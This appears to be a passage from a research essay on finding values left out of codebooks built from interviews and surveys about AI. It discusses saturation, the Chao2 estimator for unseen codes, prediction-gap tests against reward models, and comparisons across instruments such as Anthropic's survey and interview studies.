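They wanted to replace such guidelines with data, so they coded the interviews six at a time and recorded when each code first appeared. They defined saturation as the point at which new interviews change the codebook little or not at all.

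| Interviews | New codes | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 (Ghana) | 80 | 80 |
| 7–12 (Ghana) | 20 | 100 |
| 13–30 (Ghana) | 9 | 109 |
| 31–60 (Nigeria) | 5 | 114 |

After 12 interviews, the researchers had found 92% of their Ghana codes, and they concluded that saturation had largely occurred. But only one of the 36 codes that ended up most common was still missing at that point, compared with about one in six of the others. Those less common codes matter most to someone worried about minority values.

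The women also did similar work and answered identical questions in the same order. When the researchers moved to Nigeria, they needed two new codes because women working on a college campus typically didn't call themselves sex workers or their partners clients. The change was small, but it came from interviewing a new group rather than more of the old one.

The 92% is a share of the codes that anybody found. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* describes this measure as the number of themes found so far divided by the number of themes in the whole sample. A value that no one in the sample mentioned is missing from both numbers.

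Saturation also depends on how finely the coder divides the answers. *Big Meaning* (2025) used AI to code large collections of text and produced very detailed codes. It warns that researchers shouldn't expect the number of such codes to level off. The number of coarser codes may level off, and common codes settle sooner. A researcher can therefore reach saturation simply by making the codes broader.

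Coders also differ in when they stop finding anything new. *Public participation in crisis policymaking* describes how 30,000 Dutch people advised their government on relaxing Covid restrictions and wrote more than 100,000 explanations of their choices. Six coders listed the arguments in these explanations until they found no new ones. One reached that point after 200 participants and another after 500. The researchers had drawn the answers at random, so the difference probably comes largely from the coders.

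*Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric* (2024) proposes using saturation, the point at which new answers stop producing new codes, to judge whether a language model's analysis is valid. Saturation should be used with care, because a model that files everything under a broad code such as "helpfulness" will appear saturated very quickly. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a model build its own codebook, the codes grew too broad as it read more answers.

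A researcher may have a complete set of codes without fully understanding the values they label. Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi therefore treat completeness and understanding as separate goals in *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*. In PRISM, a coder would have needed a code for truthfulness after reading a handful of answers, but would have had to read many more to learn that some people meant expert consensus and others meant unpopular facts.

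Open survey answers usually need larger samples than long interviews. Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Point of data saturation was assessed using resampling methods*, repeatedly drew random samples from a survey in which patients described the burden of their treatment. After 30 people, the next person had a 32% chance of adding a new theme. The chance fell to 24% after 50 people and 12% after 100. A random sample of 150 people produced 92% of the themes in the full survey.

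Stopping when the next person has a 12% chance of adding a theme could still miss one. If the chance stayed at 12% for the next ten people, there would be a 72% chance that at least one of them added a theme (1 − 0.88^10). The real figure is somewhat lower because the chance falls as themes accumulate.

Researchers can also collect more responses from each person. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* found that even small samples produced more distinct ideas when each person gave more responses. As a rough rule, the amount of information is the number of people times the number of responses per person. Asking "anything else?" twice could be cheaper than doubling the sample.

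### Estimating how many codes are still unseen

Ecologists counting the species in a forest have a similar problem, because the rarest ones may not appear in any of their samples. Their estimators can also be applied to interviews. *Ethno-ornithology and conservation of wild birds in the semi-arid Caatinga* applies one called Chao2 to the bird species that people in northeastern Brazil mentioned. Tran and colleagues used a model from ecology to predict how a list of survey themes would grow.

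Chao2 needs only a table showing which people mentioned which codes, with each code counted once per person:

estimated total = codes found + (codes mentioned by exactly one person)² / (2 × codes mentioned by exactly two people)

Suppose 200 people answer an open question about AI, and a coder forms 30 codes from their answers. Nine of the codes appear in only one person's answer, and four appear in exactly two people's answers. The estimated total is 30 + 9² / (2 × 4), or about 40 codes, so roughly ten are still unseen.

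A second calculation seems much more reassuring. Nine of the 450 mentions are the only mention of their code, so each would have needed a new code if it had come last. About 9/450 = 2% of further mentions should therefore need a new code, and the other 98% should fit existing codes.

The two results are consistent because the unseen codes are rare. If the researchers surveyed another 200 people, they could expect around nine mentions of values that had no code. That 98% coverage is enough to summarize what most people want, but a list meant to include every value may be missing a quarter of them.

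### Why Chao2 gives a minimum

The true number of codes may be much higher than 40. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, trace the method to an inequality that Chao derived in 1987, which gives a lower bound and not a best guess. Suppose a rare code has an expected λ mentions in the sample. The chance of no mention is about e^(−λ), of one mention λe^(−λ), and of two mentions λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these up over all codes and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives:

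(expected codes with one mention)² ≤ (expected codes with none) × 2 × (expected codes with two)

Dividing by the last part shows that the expected number of unseen codes is at least the amount Chao2 adds. The two are equal only if all codes are equally common. In practice, some codes are far rarer than others, and the rarest add a lot to the unseen total but hardly appear in the sample.

Suppose there are also 50 values that only one person in 10,000 would mention. A sample of 200 should contain about one mention of them in total. That raises the number of codes found to 31 and the number mentioned only once to ten, so the estimate becomes 31 + 100/8 = 43.5. The estimate rises by only about three, although the true total is 50 higher.

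*Saved in translation?*, which applies a related estimator to medieval literature, argues that a reliable minimum is more useful than an inaccurate estimate of the total. That seems right for values too, because a developer who learns that at least ten codes are probably missing has a reason to keep looking, even without knowing whether the real number is 12 or 60.

The estimate is a minimum only on average, so a single sample can give too high a figure. Small coding decisions also change it considerably. It falls from 40 to about 36 if the coder finds a second mention for one of the nine lone codes, and rises to about 47 if the coder removes one mention from a code that had two. A coder who invents a new label for every unusual phrase will create many lone codes, which falsely suggest that values are missing. Researchers should merge synonyms before calculating the estimate, and ideally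 have two people do so separately.

Chao2 cannot detect missing values when the codebook is closed. Suppose a coder has to use a fixed list of 20 codes, and each code gets at least ten mentions. No code appears only once, so the estimate is 20 and the expected share of new mentions is zero. The list seems complete, even though the coder had no way to add to it. The same problem affects a survey with 17 options and any system that drops small clusters before counting. Researchers can therefore apply Chao2 only to open codes, before anyone has removed the rare ones.

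Even then, the ten unseen codes are ones that more people of the same sort would mention if asked the same question. If that question is about a chatbot's manners, Chao2 can't estimate how many values a question about children would bring out.

### When the codes predict too little

If researchers know both what people said and what they chose, they can check whether the codes leave out something that affects choices. They train one model to predict choices from the codes and another to predict them from the full text. If the second model does clearly better on new cases, the codes may be missing something. The researchers can then read the cases that only the second model got right.

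Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, made a similar comparison for seven datasets in which people chose between AI answers. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the answers. This small network describes the difference between two answers with a few features from a fixed set, about four out of 32 for a typical pair. A language model named the features, for example "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request". The researchers compared predictions based on these features with those of a reward model, a language model trained directly on people's choices.

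They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features provided about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, a large share for four named features per pair. A missing value could account for some of the remaining third.

The features kept 84% of the improvement that the embeddings allowed, so a large part of the gap probably arose when the researchers turned the answers into embeddings, before there were any features to name. Movva and colleagues say that embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct, and they removed questions with objectively correct answers. A wish for factual accuracy, the most common request in PRISM, could therefore be hard to detect with this method. If that wish affected choices in the remaining conversations, it might appear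 only as part of the gap.

In one dataset, some people explained in writing why they preferred one of two answers. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one feature that applied to the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features that didn't apply. The explanations that matched none of the applicable features would be a good place to look for missing values, although many are short or vague and people often misdescribe their own reasons.

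A prediction gap also can't reveal a preference that people had no chance to express. If both answers always take a secular view, nobody can show a preference for a religious one. Participants in PRISM and in a dataset called Community Alignment received the same instruction to have conversations about values, but the answers they chose between were produced differently. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone, style and whether the model engaged with the subject. Community Alignment's came from one model told to express diverse values, and they differed in content, such as how much they stressed sustainability. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower.

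In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct what a system had inferred about them from their choices. A language model wrote reasons for choosing each option and condensed them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy. After each choice, people saw these inferences and could keep, remove or change them. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, participants' edits could improve predictions of their later choices. So the inferences from choices alone had missed or misrepresented something that people could put into words.

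The named dimensions captured only 14–17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% for chatbot answers. This variation is measured in the options' embeddings and includes differences that nobody cares about, so the 6% figure does not mean that 94% of people's values are missing. Participants could edit only the dimensions they saw, so a value the language model had not generated stayed missing.

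Tests of predictive accuracy are most likely to miss rare values. If a religious concern decides one choice in 100, and a model without a code for it predicts half of those choices correctly by chance, adding the code could raise overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Researchers could easily attribute such a small gain to chance. CoVal's validation had a similar weakness, because dropping most of the criteria barely changed its predictions. Comparing accuracy with and without the code in each group of respondents would help if the concern is common in one group.

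### Asking people what the question and the codes left out

Before a survey begins, researchers can use cognitive interviews to find out how people understand its questions. An interviewer asks someone to answer a draft question while thinking aloud, then asks what particular words meant to them and what they considered mentioning but left out. For PRISM, the interviewer could have asked what "personality traits" brought to mind, and whether people thought they could mention privacy or electricity use. If several people say they didn't think the question covered such topics, it needs rewording.

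A dozen interviews are usually affordable, but they can't show how common a problem is. They may also miss worries that people are ashamed of or that none of the dozen participants has. Persistent questions can lead people to invent concerns to be helpful. The researchers can test any new wording with a split ballot.

After coding, researchers can show respondents how their answers were coded. Respondents can then point out values they wrote down but the coder missed, as well as values they hold but didn't write down. Researchers can prompt corrections more directly by asking "What is missing or wrong?" than by asking "Does this represent you?", which encourages a polite yes.

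*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) shows why approval is weak evidence. Twenty people messaged a chatbot for a month, and an AI inferred their values from the conversations. In two-hour interviews, the participants examined those inferences, the evidence behind them and the AI's attempts to answer as they would. They had also filled in a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. The AI's predictions agreed moderately with their answers, but it systematically overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition.

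Even so, 13 of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values. A company that asked only for an overall verdict might have concluded that its method worked and never learned that the method understated tradition. Participants' specific objections, that the AI read too much into what they happened to say or missed cultural nuances, are more useful than that verdict.

A check like this can also raise false alarms, since someone may reject an accurate code because it is unflattering. People who reply to a second request probably differ from those who don't. Researchers who run anonymous surveys can't send a second request, so they would have to build the check into the original session.

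### Other people and other instruments

A value can also be missing because the people who hold it weren't asked. Yun and colleagues cite a survey in which AI practitioners put more emphasis on fairness, while the general public prioritized safety, privacy and performance. A codebook built from interviews with practitioners could easily underrepresent privacy.

Targeted recruitment is a much more efficient way to detect a missing value than enlarging a general sample. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population, and 10% of its members would mention a particular value. Thirty interviews within the group have a 96% chance of including at least one mention. A random sample of the whole population would need nearly 3,200 people for the same chance. But it is hard to know which group to approach. A single mention may also reflect only one person's view, so researchers would need to interview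 more members of the group before treating the value as shared.

Comparing results from two instruments can suggest where a value may be missing. Anthropic, for example, used fixed lists with Americans for its Public Record and open interviews with Claude users around the world.

| Subject | Public Record | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with disabilities | 36% chose it among their top three hopes | Not one of the nine categories of hope |
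| Loss of thinking skills | 56% worried | 16% raised it as a concern |
| Misinformation | 52% worried | 14% raised it as a concern |
| Unreliable answers | Not among the harms named in Anthropic's summary | The most common concern, at 27% |

The large gaps for thinking skills and misinformation don't point to a missing value, since both subjects have a category in each study. The list reminded people of these harms, and the two samples were very different. By contrast, helping people with disabilities, in the first row, was the second most common hope in the survey, but someone who read only the nine hopes from the interviews wouldn't know that anybody had raised it.

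Anthropic quotes a mute user in Ukraine who built a text-to-speech program with Claude, and a South Korean user who made video-editing software for people with hearing disabilities. These quotes describe what AI had already done, so they don't show how many interviewees hoped AI would help people with disabilities. Anthropic could find out by running a new classifier over the transcripts. If many people expressed this hope, the nine categories have a coding omission. If almost nobody did, the magic-wand question may not have brought it out, or Claude users may care about it less.

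Unreliability, by contrast, may not have been among the survey's 20 harms. If so, respondents had no way to choose it, and the Public Record has an elicitation omission. Anyone with the questionnaire could quickly check this.

Differences between the samples cause most of the false alarms in such comparisons. Anthropic could reduce them by comparing its roughly 23,000 North American interviewees with the 2,717 Americans in the survey who use AI every day both at work and in private. Differences in coding can also cause false alarms. In *Participatory methods used in the evaluation of medical devices*, one researcher coded the focus groups, interviews and survey to keep the coding consistent, then looked for themes that only one of the three had produced.

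Comparing sources can't reveal a value that is absent from all of them. The Public Record covered Americans aged 16 and over who answer online surveys, the interviews required a Claude account, and PRISM required English. All three would miss a ten-year-old in rural Senegal with an AI toy. Their codebooks could pass every check and still contain nothing this child wants. Researchers should therefore publish their list of values with a list of the people they didn't ask.
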